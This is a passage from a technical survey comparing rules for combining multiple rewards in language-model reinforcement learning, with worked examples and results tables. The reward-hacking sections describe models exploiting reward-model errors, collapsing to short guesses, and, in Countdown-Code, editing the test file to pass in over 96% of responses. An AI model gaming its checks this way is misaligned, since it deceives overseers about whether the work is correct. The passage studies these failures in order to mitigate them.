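Training on accuracy alone ended with an accuracy of 0.535, compared with 0.359 for training on the equal-weight sum. Accuracy fell from its peak by 0.059 in the first case and 0.141 in the second, so most of the decline under the equal-weight sum came from combining the rewards rather than from unstable training.

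But the equal-weight sum worked as intended. Its scores add up to 2.32, compared with 2.03 for the accuracy-only model. Equal weights give two points to a short, clear, wrong answer and also to a long, clear, correct one, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that the optimizer failed. A developer who dislikes the result has a reason to change the weights or the rule.

The conciseness reward adds to the pressure because the average length that responses have to beat falls as they get shorter, so a model can keep earning the reward only by shortening its answers further. Conciseness also starts at its maximum score of 1, because there is no average to beat before training begins. If a bargaining rule used these starting scores as the fallback, no policy could gain on conciseness, and any policy that ever gave a long answer would fall below the fallback.

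Other tasks produced more extreme cases. With equal weights, the pass rate of programs written for MBPP, a coding dataset, fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens. On a news summarization dataset, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4 and lost most of their coverage of the reference summary. The one safety dataset was uninformative because its harmlessness score, which came from a classifier for toxic language, was already 0.999 before training.

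Lu and Jiang also trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Accuracy fell from its peak on four of them and rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3 8B. These runs show that interference isn't limited to very small models. However, they used the equal-weight sum or dynamic weighting, so they don't compare the bargaining rules at that scale.

### Nash-MTL and Tchebycheff on instructions

The clearest figures for Nash-MTL come from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. Constraint following is the share of instructions that a response obeys. Helpfulness here is the word count divided by 150, capped at 1, so it conflicts directly with conciseness. The model was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B, and the table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs.

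| Method | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 ± 0.31 | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.24 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Lagrangian | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.76 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.03 |
| MGDA | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.54 ± 0.03 | 0.96 ± 0.02 |
| Sum with weights 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 0.61 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |

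Nash-MTL was no better than the equal-weight sum on helpfulness or constraint following, and its helpfulness varied widely across its three runs. The product of the three average scores was 0.41 for Nash-MTL and 0.45 for the equal-weight sum. So bargaining over each step didn't produce the larger Nash product at the end of training, which fits the earlier point that bargaining over steps and maximizing the final Nash product have different solutions.

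Smooth Tchebycheff did worst, although it is meant to protect the reward that is furthest behind. Its policies collapsed to one-token responses. They probably couldn't recover because such responses receive almost identical scores, which leaves training with almost no differences to learn from, however the rewards are weighted. The Lagrangian method achieved the best constraint following but missed its target of 0.85 for conciseness.

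The three scores in the last row, which used unequal weights, add up to 2.56, whereas training directly on the equal-weight total reached only 2.31. Each run measures conciseness against its own average length, so the totals aren't strictly comparable, but the last row also scores higher on the first two columns alone, 1.61 to 1.41. So the equal-weight runs stopped well short of the best equal-weight policy. With optimization errors this large, a ranking of methods on one small model reflects the training algorithms more than the rules they are meant to implement.

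### Why one reward falls while the total rises

Lu and Jiang explain interference with a covariance law. Let s be the combined score that training maximizes, and let η be the size of a small step that shifts probability towards responses with a higher s. The expected value of reward i then changes by approximately

η · Cov(rᵢ, s)

The covariance is computed over the current policy's responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. A reward rises if responses that score well on it also tend to have a high combined score, and falls if they tend to have a low one.

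Their example has two responses. Suppose the good one is correct but long and unclear, so it earns one point, while the bad one is wrong but short and clear, so it earns two. If the policy gives the bad response with probability p, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is

p(1 − p) · (accuracy of good − accuracy of bad) · (total of good − total of bad)

With p = ½ this is ¼ · 1 · (−1) = −0.25. The step multiplies the odds of the bad response by exp(η), so with η = 0.1 its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.525. Accuracy falls by 0.025, which matches the formula. Further steps drive accuracy towards zero while the combined score keeps improving. If accuracy had a weight above 2, it would rise instead.

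For an equal-weight sum, dividing this covariance by the two standard deviations gives the MO-GRPO correlation from the previous section. The law also implies that under policy-level maximin, a small enough exact step cannot lower the worst-off reward, because s is that reward and its covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative. The Nash weights do not guarantee this for any single reward, because a large negative covariance with a competing reward can outweigh them.

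The evidence for the law as a warning signal is mixed. On IFEval, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness ended 0.04 below its starting value under the equal-weight sum. On MATH-500, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, yet accuracy fell from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang attribute this drop to the law covering only one small step. That can't be the whole explanation, since a reward that rises at every small step doesn't fall overall. The derivation also assumes that a step can adjust the responses to each prompt separately, whereas a real update changes parameters that all prompts share, so improving the answers to one problem can worsen the answers to another.

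COVER, the paper's own method, starts from the equal-weight sum and raises a reward's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal drops below a target. With a high target for accuracy, it raised final accuracy on the base Qwen2.5 model from 0.358 to 0.435, averaged over three runs. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, and conciseness had fallen from 0.959 to 0.859. With a lower target of 0.15, the listed default, final accuracy was 0.351, no better than the equal-weight sum. Users of COVER therefore still have to decide how much accuracy matters, but they do so by setting targets instead of weights.

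### Separate reward models for groups

Experiments with groups of people have mostly compared maximin with some kind of average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues made the best-known argument for maximin in this setting in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). They credit *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker and colleagues, 2022) with the idea of learning several reward functions and then aggregating them.

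Their starting point is an impossibility result for a single pooled reward model. If rewards are linear in a response's features, the distance between the pooled model's parameters and those of group u is at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the data, D limits the size of the features, and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, ε is the largest difference between their probabilities of making a given choice. The bound for a group that supplies 10% of the data is nine times the bound for the group that supplies the other 90%. A second step shows that the mismatch leaves the group with less value than it could have had from a policy trained on its own reward. It also shows that the guaranteed minimum loss grows as the penalty for leaving the reference model weakens.

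The result is evidence against pooling, but it doesn't favor maximin over the other alternatives. It measures each group's loss relative to a policy tailored to that group. When groups disagree, no shared policy can match all of their tailored policies, whichever rule selects it.

The method first sorts people into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting the models, and repeating. At each step of policy training, it then finds the group with the lowest expected score and makes one update towards that group's reward. Because it compares the groups' scores rather than their gains over a fallback, each reward model's arbitrary zero point affects which group counts as worst off.

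In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated people preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while maximin produced reviews that were both positive and short. A larger test used Tulu 2 7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 favored over the untrained model's when judging by each group's preferences. Each cell lists the percentages for the two groups.

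| Pair of groups | Maximin | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 / 60.0 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 55.1 / 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 / 55.6 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

A pooled reward model clearly fails a small minority. When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, it predicted the minority's choices with 42% accuracy, worse than guessing. But maximin was trained on data with equal groups, so the fair comparison is the middle column, where maximin's advantage ranges from 0.8 to 8 points. The test used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points.

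Chakraborty and colleagues compared two reward models under maximin with one pooled reward model, but they also left out the most useful baseline, an equal-weight sum of the same two models. Their experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from maximin and how much from separating the groups.

### The average against the minimum

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, compared the rules using the same group rewards under each one. They trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to answer opinion surveys. The groups were countries in one dataset and demographic groups within the United States in the other. The model either estimated how popular each answer option was or ranked the options. The prompt asked about a typical group without naming one, so a single answer had to suit every group. Each group's reward, between 0 and 1, measured how closely that answer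 matched the group's preferences.

The researchers compared the average reward, the minimum reward and an adaptive rule, applying each to single responses. The adaptive rule keeps a running average h of each group's rewards and gives the group a weight proportional to exp((1 − h)/0.1). Two groups with running averages of 0.8 and 0.7 would get weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The rule then combines the weighted rewards with a logarithm of averaged exponentials. Because the weights add up to 1 and no reward exceeds 1, this formula is nearly linear and behaves much like a weighted sum that favors groups with poor past results. The adaptive rule returns to the plain average when the groups' rewards are almost equal.

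The table shows scores on the ranking task. In each cell, the first number is the average over groups and the second is the worst-off group's score.

| Survey and model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma 2 2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
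| US groups, Gemma 2 2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The minimum rule gave the worst-off group a higher score than the average rule did in all six rows, as expected from theory. Its effect on the average score varied. For Llama on the country survey, the average score fell from 0.526 to 0.451, while the worst-off country gained only 0.014. In three other rows, the minimum rule also had a slightly higher average score. The adaptive rule's best result was with Gemma, where the worst-off country scored 28% higher than under the average rule.

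The popularity task didn't reproduce the expected difference. With Gemma on the country survey, the worst-off country scored 0.808 under the minimum rule and 0.812 under the average rule. Under the adaptive rule, the worst-off country scored 0.843, and the average score was 0.861, also higher than the average rule's 0.839. If a policy maximized the average reward, no other policy could have a higher average, except because of differences between training and test questions or in the penalty for leaving the reference model. So at least part of the adaptive rule's advantage probably comes from easier optimization. With Qwen3, training on the average slightly lowered the score, from 0.730 before reinforcement learning to 0.726.

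Srewa and colleagues also report a fairness index based on the spread of rewards between groups. On the country survey's popularity task, the average rule's index was 0.030 to 0.032 lower than the minimum rule's for every model and similarity measure. This difference is oddly regular for separate training runs, so the group scores are a safer basis for comparison.

These scores come from a separate model that predicts each group's preferences, not directly from people. The model's predictions are both the training reward and the standard for the final test. The results tables give one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs. The task also avoids maximin's main difficulty, the lack of a common scale, because every group's reward has the same range by construction.

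### Curved rewards

A developer can also bend each reward before adding, so that an extra point counts for less when the score is already high. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the sum of the scores for each response with

log σ(r₁ − ref₁) + … + log σ(rₙ − refₙ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Each refᵢ is the score of a reference response that counts as good enough. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, σ(rᵢ − refᵢ) is the probability that an annotator prefers the new response to the reference on quality i. If the judgments on different qualities are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the new response is preferred on all of them.

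Suppose one response wins with probability 0.9 on both qualities, and another wins with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw scores have the same total, so an ordinary sum scores them equally. The probability of winning on both is 0.81 for the first, more balanced response and 0.45 for the second. With a penalty coefficient of 1, training on the transformed rewards therefore favors the balanced response by an additional factor of 1.8.

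This is a per-response product rule that uses probabilities of winning in place of gains. These probabilities are always positive, so the rule avoids the Nash product's trouble with zero and negative gains. The weight on each reward is 1 − σ(rᵢ − refᵢ), the probability of losing to the reference, so it never exceeds 1. When every score is far below its reference, all the weights are close to 1 and the rule is nearly an ordinary sum. The rule resembles maximin when every score is far above its reference, because the smallest margin then dominates. Subtracting the reference removes the arbitrary zero point of the scores, but multiplying a reward by 10 still changes the outcome.

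The choice of reference therefore matters. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that", so a response counts as harmless enough if it is preferred to a refusal. For helpfulness, they used the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with many penalty strengths. An external model judged the responses. The transformed sum improved on the starting model more than the raw sum did, at every distance from that model. The raw sum usually lost on one of the two qualities. The experiment didn't include maximin or the Nash product.

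Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a good whose next unit is extremely valuable to someone who has almost none of it and nearly worthless to someone who has plenty. With a threshold τ for an acceptable score, their transformation is

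- [(r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ) above the threshold, or log(r − τ + 1) if γ = 1
- β(r − τ) at or below the threshold

Here β is the penalty for each point below the threshold, not the KL coefficient. A larger γ flattens the curve faster above the threshold. Without the added 1, summing these curves would rank responses with positive gains in the same order as a power mean with p = 1 − γ, so γ = 0 would match the sum and γ = 1 the Nash product. The added 1 has the same effect as adding a constant to every gain, which moves the rule back towards the sum.

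The choice of γ can change which response wins. In the earlier example with three responses, A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.4, 0.4). With τ = 0 and γ = 1, A and B each get 0.69 and C gets 0.67, so C, the balanced response, loses, although the Nash product would choose it. With γ = 2, A and B each get 0.50 and C gets 0.57, so C wins.

In their experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward and left helpfulness unchanged. They chose τ = 0, γ = 1 and β = 2 after searching over several settings. In the example about the serial killer, response A scores 1 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, and the harmful response B scores 3 and −2. The plain sum gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 1. With the transformation, the totals are 2.10 for A and −1 for B. B then overtakes A only if helpfulness gets more than 2.55 times its original weight, compared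 with 2 times under the plain sum.

The experiment trained Gemma 2B and used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as the judge. Excluding ties, the judge rated answers from the model trained on transformed rewards as more harmless than those from the model trained on the plain sum 75% of the time, and more helpful 52% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61%, which implies that more than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. By this measure, the transformation improved harmlessness without reducing helpfulness, but only on a minority of prompts.

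Reducing β from 2 to 1, which halves the penalty for harmful responses, caused a severe drop in helpfulness because the model began to avoid answering. This is hard to explain, since a weaker penalty for harm should reduce refusals, and it may reflect unstable training more than the shape of the curve. In the main comparison, the plain sum used equal weights, while the transformed version doubled the penalty for harmlessness scores below zero. A plain sum with a larger weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of the same improvement.

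## Reward hacking under each rule

A training score can rise while the model gets worse. One cause is a reward model that gives high scores to bad responses, which the policy then learns to produce. The other is a combined objective that rewards an easy quality so heavily that the policy improves it at the expense of a harder one, even if every reward measures something real. A combining rule can cause the second failure by itself, but it can limit the damage from a flawed reward model only if another reward gives the bad responses low scores.

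### A response that fools a reward model

Suppose three ordinary responses score (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) on two rewards, and the fallback scores zero on both. A fourth response, the hack, is worthless but scores (3, 0) by exploiting an error in the first reward model. If each rule must choose a single response, only maximizing the sum selects the hack. The bargaining rules select (0.5, 0.5), because the hack does not improve on the fallback on the second reward.

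At the policy level, the bargaining rules also select policies that sometimes give the hack. A policy that gives the hack with probability p and otherwise gives the response that scores (0, 1) has average scores of (3p, 1 − p). The Nash product is largest at p = ½, the Kalai-Smorodinsky fractions are equal at p = ½, and the two averages are equal at p = ¼. The table shows how often each rule's best policy gives the hack, and how this changes if the hack also scores 0.6 on the second reward.

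| Rule | Hack (3, 0), single responses | Hack (3, 0), policy level | Hack (3, 0.6), single responses | Hack (3, 0.6), policy level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Nash product | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0% | 50% | 100% | 71% |
| Maximin | 0% | 25% | 100% | 29% |

The percentages understate the harm to the policy. Without the hack, all three bargaining rules would reach average scores of (0.5, 0.5). With the hack scoring (3, 0), maximin's measured scores are 0.75 on both rewards, but its true scores are 0 and 0.75 because the hack has replaced every response that was really good on the first quality.

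If a larger error gives the hack a score of (30, 0), maximin at policy level uses it only 3% of the time, because a few hacked responses are enough to raise the first reward model's average score to the second's. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still use it half the time because they are scale invariant, so they treat a tenfold error in the best score like a change of units.

For single responses, the rules also differ in how high a hack must score on the second reward to win. A hack that scores 3 on the first reward beats a response scoring (0.5, 0.5) if its second score is above 0.5 under the minimum, 0.17 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, or 0.08 under the product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky threshold is lower than the minimum's because the hack inflates the ideal point. If the first score rises to 30, the Kalai-Smorodinsky and product thresholds fall to 0.017 and 0.008, while the minimum's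 stays at 0.5. The minimum is therefore the safest of the four rules against a very large error in one reward model, provided the scores share a meaningful scale.

### Multiplying instead of adding

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, tested a reward that multiplies two scores for each response, with a fallback of zero. The first score is 1 if the response passes a program's correctness check and 0 otherwise. The second comes from a discriminator, a model trained alongside the policy to distinguish its responses from demonstrations, which estimates the probability that a response is a demonstration.

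The test of reward hacking was Countdown-Code, in which a model has to reach a target number by combining three or four integers. The model returns a file with its solution and a copy of the file that tests the solution. The training reward comes from running the returned test file, so a model can pass by editing the test. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them contained this kind of cheating.

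Training on the test result alone led to cheating in more than 96% of responses, even with a KL penalty. With the product of the two rewards, the cheating rate was 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Adding the rewards instead of multiplying them made a large difference on this task but very little on a second task, fixing bugs in Python programs.

A calculation with invented discriminator scores shows why. Suppose the discriminator gives an edited test file a probability of 0.02 and an honest attempt 0.5, and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time. Adding the two rewards gives 1.02 for cheating and an average of 0.7 for an honest attempt. Multiplying them gives 0.02 for cheating and an average of 0.1 for an honest attempt. In bug fixing, the discriminator gives high scores mainly to small edits like those human programmers make. Such edits can also pass the tests, so the policy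 can get both rewards.

The result depends on having a reward that detects the hack. In the Countdown-Code run, cheating briefly became more common around step 30 and then almost disappeared. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had learned to classify cheating responses as the model's own, which a frozen reward model couldn't have done. They also note that the second factor must never be negative, since the policy would then lose reward by being correct. The Nash product has the same problem with gains below the fallback.

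### Several reward models for one quality

A developer can also train several reward models for the same quality and combine their scores. Disagreement then means that at least one model is wrong, not that two goals conflict. The obvious ways to combine the scores are to take their mean or their minimum, and two studies from 2023 reached different conclusions about which is better.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment, and they reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. For each prompt, they generated up to 12,500 responses and selected the one with the highest mean or the highest minimum score across the five models. As the number of responses grew, selecting by the mean eventually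 produced responses that the large model scored lower, but selecting by the minimum did not. In reinforcement learning, the minimum prevented this decline only when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human comparisons and found the minimum worse overall, although the differences between rules were small. In a summarization test, the mean of five reward models pretrained with different random seeds beat the untrained policy on 90% of prompts, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The mean of five that shared a pretrained model and differed only in later training reached 87.3%.

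The minimum came out slightly ahead with smaller reward models on the summarization task. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that individual errors vary more in that setting, which could also explain the minimum's success in the other study, which used small models and noisy labels. Each model's zero point can differ between prompts, so before they could use a minimum, they had to add a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

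Neither rule stopped the hacks that all five models rewarded. Summaries doubled in length, and after training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. In the human comparison data, 8% of answers were lists, and they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why such errors survive. If J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

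σ² · [1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J]

Averaging five reward models with independent errors, each of variance σ², gives an error variance of 0.2σ². If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ², and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In tests on real evaluators, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

The minimum can't remove a shared error either. Suppose model j gives a response the score q + c + eⱼ, where q is true quality, c is an error common to all models and eⱼ is the model's own error. The mean is q + c plus the average of the individual errors, and the minimum is q + c plus the lowest of them, so both contain all of c. Comparing the models' scores can't reveal c, because a response with one point less quality and one point more shared error would get the same scores. Finding c requires outside evidence, such as an answer key.

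Searching over more candidates makes the problem worse, though slowly. If a system picks the best of K candidates by mean score and the errors are normally distributed, the expected overestimate is at most √(2v · log K), where v is the variance above. This excludes any error that is the same for all responses to a prompt. With σ = 1, five models and 32 candidates, the limit is 1.2 points for independent errors and 2.0 for errors with a correlation of 0.5. With 1,024 candidates, the limit for the correlated errors rises to 2.9.

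Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers from a very small language model on school mathematics problems. Over 120 problems, choosing by the minimum score gave a correct answer 13 times, by the mean score 12 times, and by the best single evaluator's score 9 times. A difference of one problem is too small to show whether the minimum or the mean is better. The results support using several evaluators more than they support any particular way of combining them.

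*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to policies instead of scores. The method splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each with a version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Apart from a correction for each prompt, the final policy gives every response a probability proportional to its lowest probability under any of these policies. In the earlier MPO example, where two policies favor different responses, the compromise response would have a probability of 94% instead of 63%.

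With finitely many prompts and responses, the method provably competes with any policy whose responses the data cover well. Standard DPO has this guarantee only if the data cover the responses of every possible policy. The method also improved on DPO in experiments with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. But the proof assumes that annotators' choices follow the true reward through the Bradley-Terry formula. If annotators share a liking for lists, that liking is part of the true reward under this assumption, and taking the minimum preserves it.

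### When the easy reward wins

Training can go wrong even when the rewards are accurate. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) presents a theorem about this. The setup has one prompt, a primary reward such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward such as brevity. Each reward is either 0 or 1. The policy can make a serious attempt, give an easy response such as a short guess, or give a response that earns neither reward. The table gives the probability of each outcome for serious attempts and easy responses.

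| Response | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy response | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Serious attempt | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η measures how compatible the rewards are, and ρ is the chance that a serious attempt earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both. The theorem covers every per-response rule f that treats the two rewards alike, never falls when a reward rises, and pays more for earning one reward than for earning none. Under any such rule, the easy response's expected payment is higher by

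(1 − η)(1 − ρ) · [f(1, 0) − f(0, 0)]

This is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. By the theorem, GRPO then converges from any starting policy to always giving the easy response, provided it follows its average update exactly. The proof pairs the outcomes of the two responses so that either both responses earn both rewards, or the easy response earns one and the serious attempt earns at most one. A response's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the easy response has the higher average advantage throughout training.

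With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the summed reward averages 1.10 for the easy response and 1.01 for a serious attempt. In a calculation that started with 45% serious attempts and 5% easy responses, serious attempts became more common at first, but the easy response later overtook them and reached 99% after about 10,000 updates.

Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the designer wants. If the designer values the two rewards equally, the easy response is better on average. It is worse only if the designer values the primary reward more than 1/ρ times as much as the auxiliary one (1.11 times in the example).

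The theorem doesn't apply to a per-response minimum or product with a fallback of zero, because both rules give zero to a response that earns only one reward. But these rules don't favor the serious attempt either. Both kinds of response earn both rewards with probability η, so their expected combined rewards are equal, and training favors whichever kind is more common at the start. If η is zero, every response gets zero and the policy learns nothing.

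Common adjustments to the product restore the theorem's premise. Adding 1 to every gain makes the product 1, 2 or 4 for zero, one or two rewards, so earning one reward again scores higher than earning none. Taking the logarithm of each response's product, with a floor of 0.01 on each gain, gives −9.2, −4.6 and 0. These values are evenly spaced, like the sums 0, 1 and 2, so GRPO gives the same advantages as it does for the sum. Li and colleagues noted the same equivalence for the log σ rule of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues when the rewards are 0 or 1, and confirmed it in training runs.

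Suppose the rules are applied at policy level, with η = 0 and ρ = 0.9. A policy that gives the easy response with probability q, and otherwise makes a serious attempt, has average primary reward 0.9(1 − q) and average auxiliary reward q. The rules give the following results.

| Rule | Easy responses | Average primary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 100% | 0 |
| Nash product | 50% | 0.45 |
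| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50% | 0.45 |
| Maximin | 47% | 0.47 |

The bargaining rules prevent a complete collapse, but under them the policy earns only about half of the 0.9 it could earn on the primary reward. They can also favor guessing on hard problems. Suppose ρ is 0.9 on half of the prompts and 0.1 on the other half. The Nash product of the overall averages is then largest when the policy attempts every easier problem and guesses on every harder one. Average accuracy is still 45%, so the average alone wouldn't show that the policy guesses on half of the prompts.

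### Gating one reward on another

Li and colleagues propose paying for the auxiliary reward only if the response earns the primary one. With primary reward P, auxiliary reward A and a positive constant λ, each response gets

P · (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct but long answer scores ½, and a correct and short one scores 1. Up to a constant factor, this rule is a per-response Nash product with a fallback of 0 for the primary reward and −1/λ for the auxiliary reward. A response scores zero without the primary reward, but missing only the auxiliary reward lowers the score without making it zero. Li and colleagues prove that, in the two-reward model, GRPO with this rule converges to serious attempts whenever λ > 0, ρ > 0 and η < 1.

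The full method, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), also chooses which reward acts as the gate. It trains a test policy on each reward alone for 300 steps and picks the reward whose policy stays closest to the starting model, measured by KL divergence per token. This assumes that a reward with an easy shortcut pulls the policy towards very unusual responses. TAG selected correctness in every test, but a developer will often already know which reward matters most. A small change in the policy also doesn't prove that a reward is sound, and the gate offers no protection if the model can hack it.

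The main experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on difficult mathematics problems. One auxiliary reward gave points for answers shorter than 200 tokens. The other was deliberately faulty and gave points for negative final answers, which were correct on only about 5% of problems. The table gives pass@4, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

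| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal-weight sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Per-response minimum | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
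| TAG | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, the equal-weight sum reduced both models to guesses of about nine tokens. TAG scored 0.581 on the 4B model, against 0.220 for the sum, and its answers were 44% shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone. MO-GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately, collapsed in all four settings.

The sum succeeded at its own objective. On the 4B model, average correctness and brevity added up to 1.21 under the sum and 1.14 under TAG. The minimum failed at its own objective, which rewards only answers that are both correct and short. Just 20.5% of answers were both under the minimum, compared with 33.2% under TAG. A correct but long solution earns nothing under the minimum, so training does not reinforce the ability to solve problems while the model learns to be brief, and the model can earn some reward more quickly by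 guessing.

The minimum was also unreliable with the faulty reward. On the 95% of problems without a negative solution, no response could earn both rewards, so every response scored zero, including correct ones. The 1.7B model stalled at 0.387, while the 4B model gave negative answers 76% of the time. The brevity reward was less harmful on two Llama models, where accuracy under the minimum stayed between 55% and 62%. TAG reached 66% and 63%, and training on correctness alone reached 77%. These experiments didn't include the plain product or any bargaining rule at policy level.

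Giving the auxiliary reward a small weight worked in only one of the four settings, partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and four of them are short, the short ones get an advantage of 1 and the long ones −1, whether brevity has a weight of 0.5 or 0.001. A small weight therefore offers little protection on hard problems, where such groups are common.

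The sum failed in other settings too. In programming, when the sum included a reward for programs that finish almost instantly, the 4B model's pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.585 under TAG. Many of the programs simply exited. The sum also failed with a larger model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 trained with the negative-answer reward. Its accuracy held for most of the run and then fell to 4%, while TAG finished at 71%.

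### Adjusting the weights during training

In September 2026, Yuan, Fan and colleagues reported a similar collapse in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length reward rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to its maximum of 2.

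A correct answer with the right format and length would have earned 3 points, more than any wrong answer. But the model could still earn 2 points with a short, well-formatted wrong answer. Once most answers in a group are of this kind, GRPO has few correct ones to reinforce.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights from recent training data. With the default settings, each reward's weight is proportional to the product of three factors:

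- **Shortfall:** log(1 + exp(5(m − mᵢ))), where mᵢ is the reward's recent average and m is the mean of these averages over all the rewards.
- **Volatility:** 1 + sᵢ/mᵢ, where sᵢ is the reward's standard deviation.
- **Progress:** log(1 + exp(−5Δᵢ)), where Δᵢ is the latest change in the reward's average.

Suppose all three rewards are 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.1, format and length each average 0.95, and none of these averages is changing. AMRP then gives accuracy 43 times the weight of each of the others. With a fallback of zero, the Nash weights would make that ratio 9.5, so AMRP is closer to maximin than the Nash rule is. Like maximin, AMRP needs rewards on a common scale.

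The table shows average scores on three mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3 4B.

| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Fixed weights in the ratio 2:1:1 raised accuracy only to 45.9. The training algorithm mattered almost as much as the weights. With PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, equal weights reached 54.3, and AMRP raised this to 57.8.

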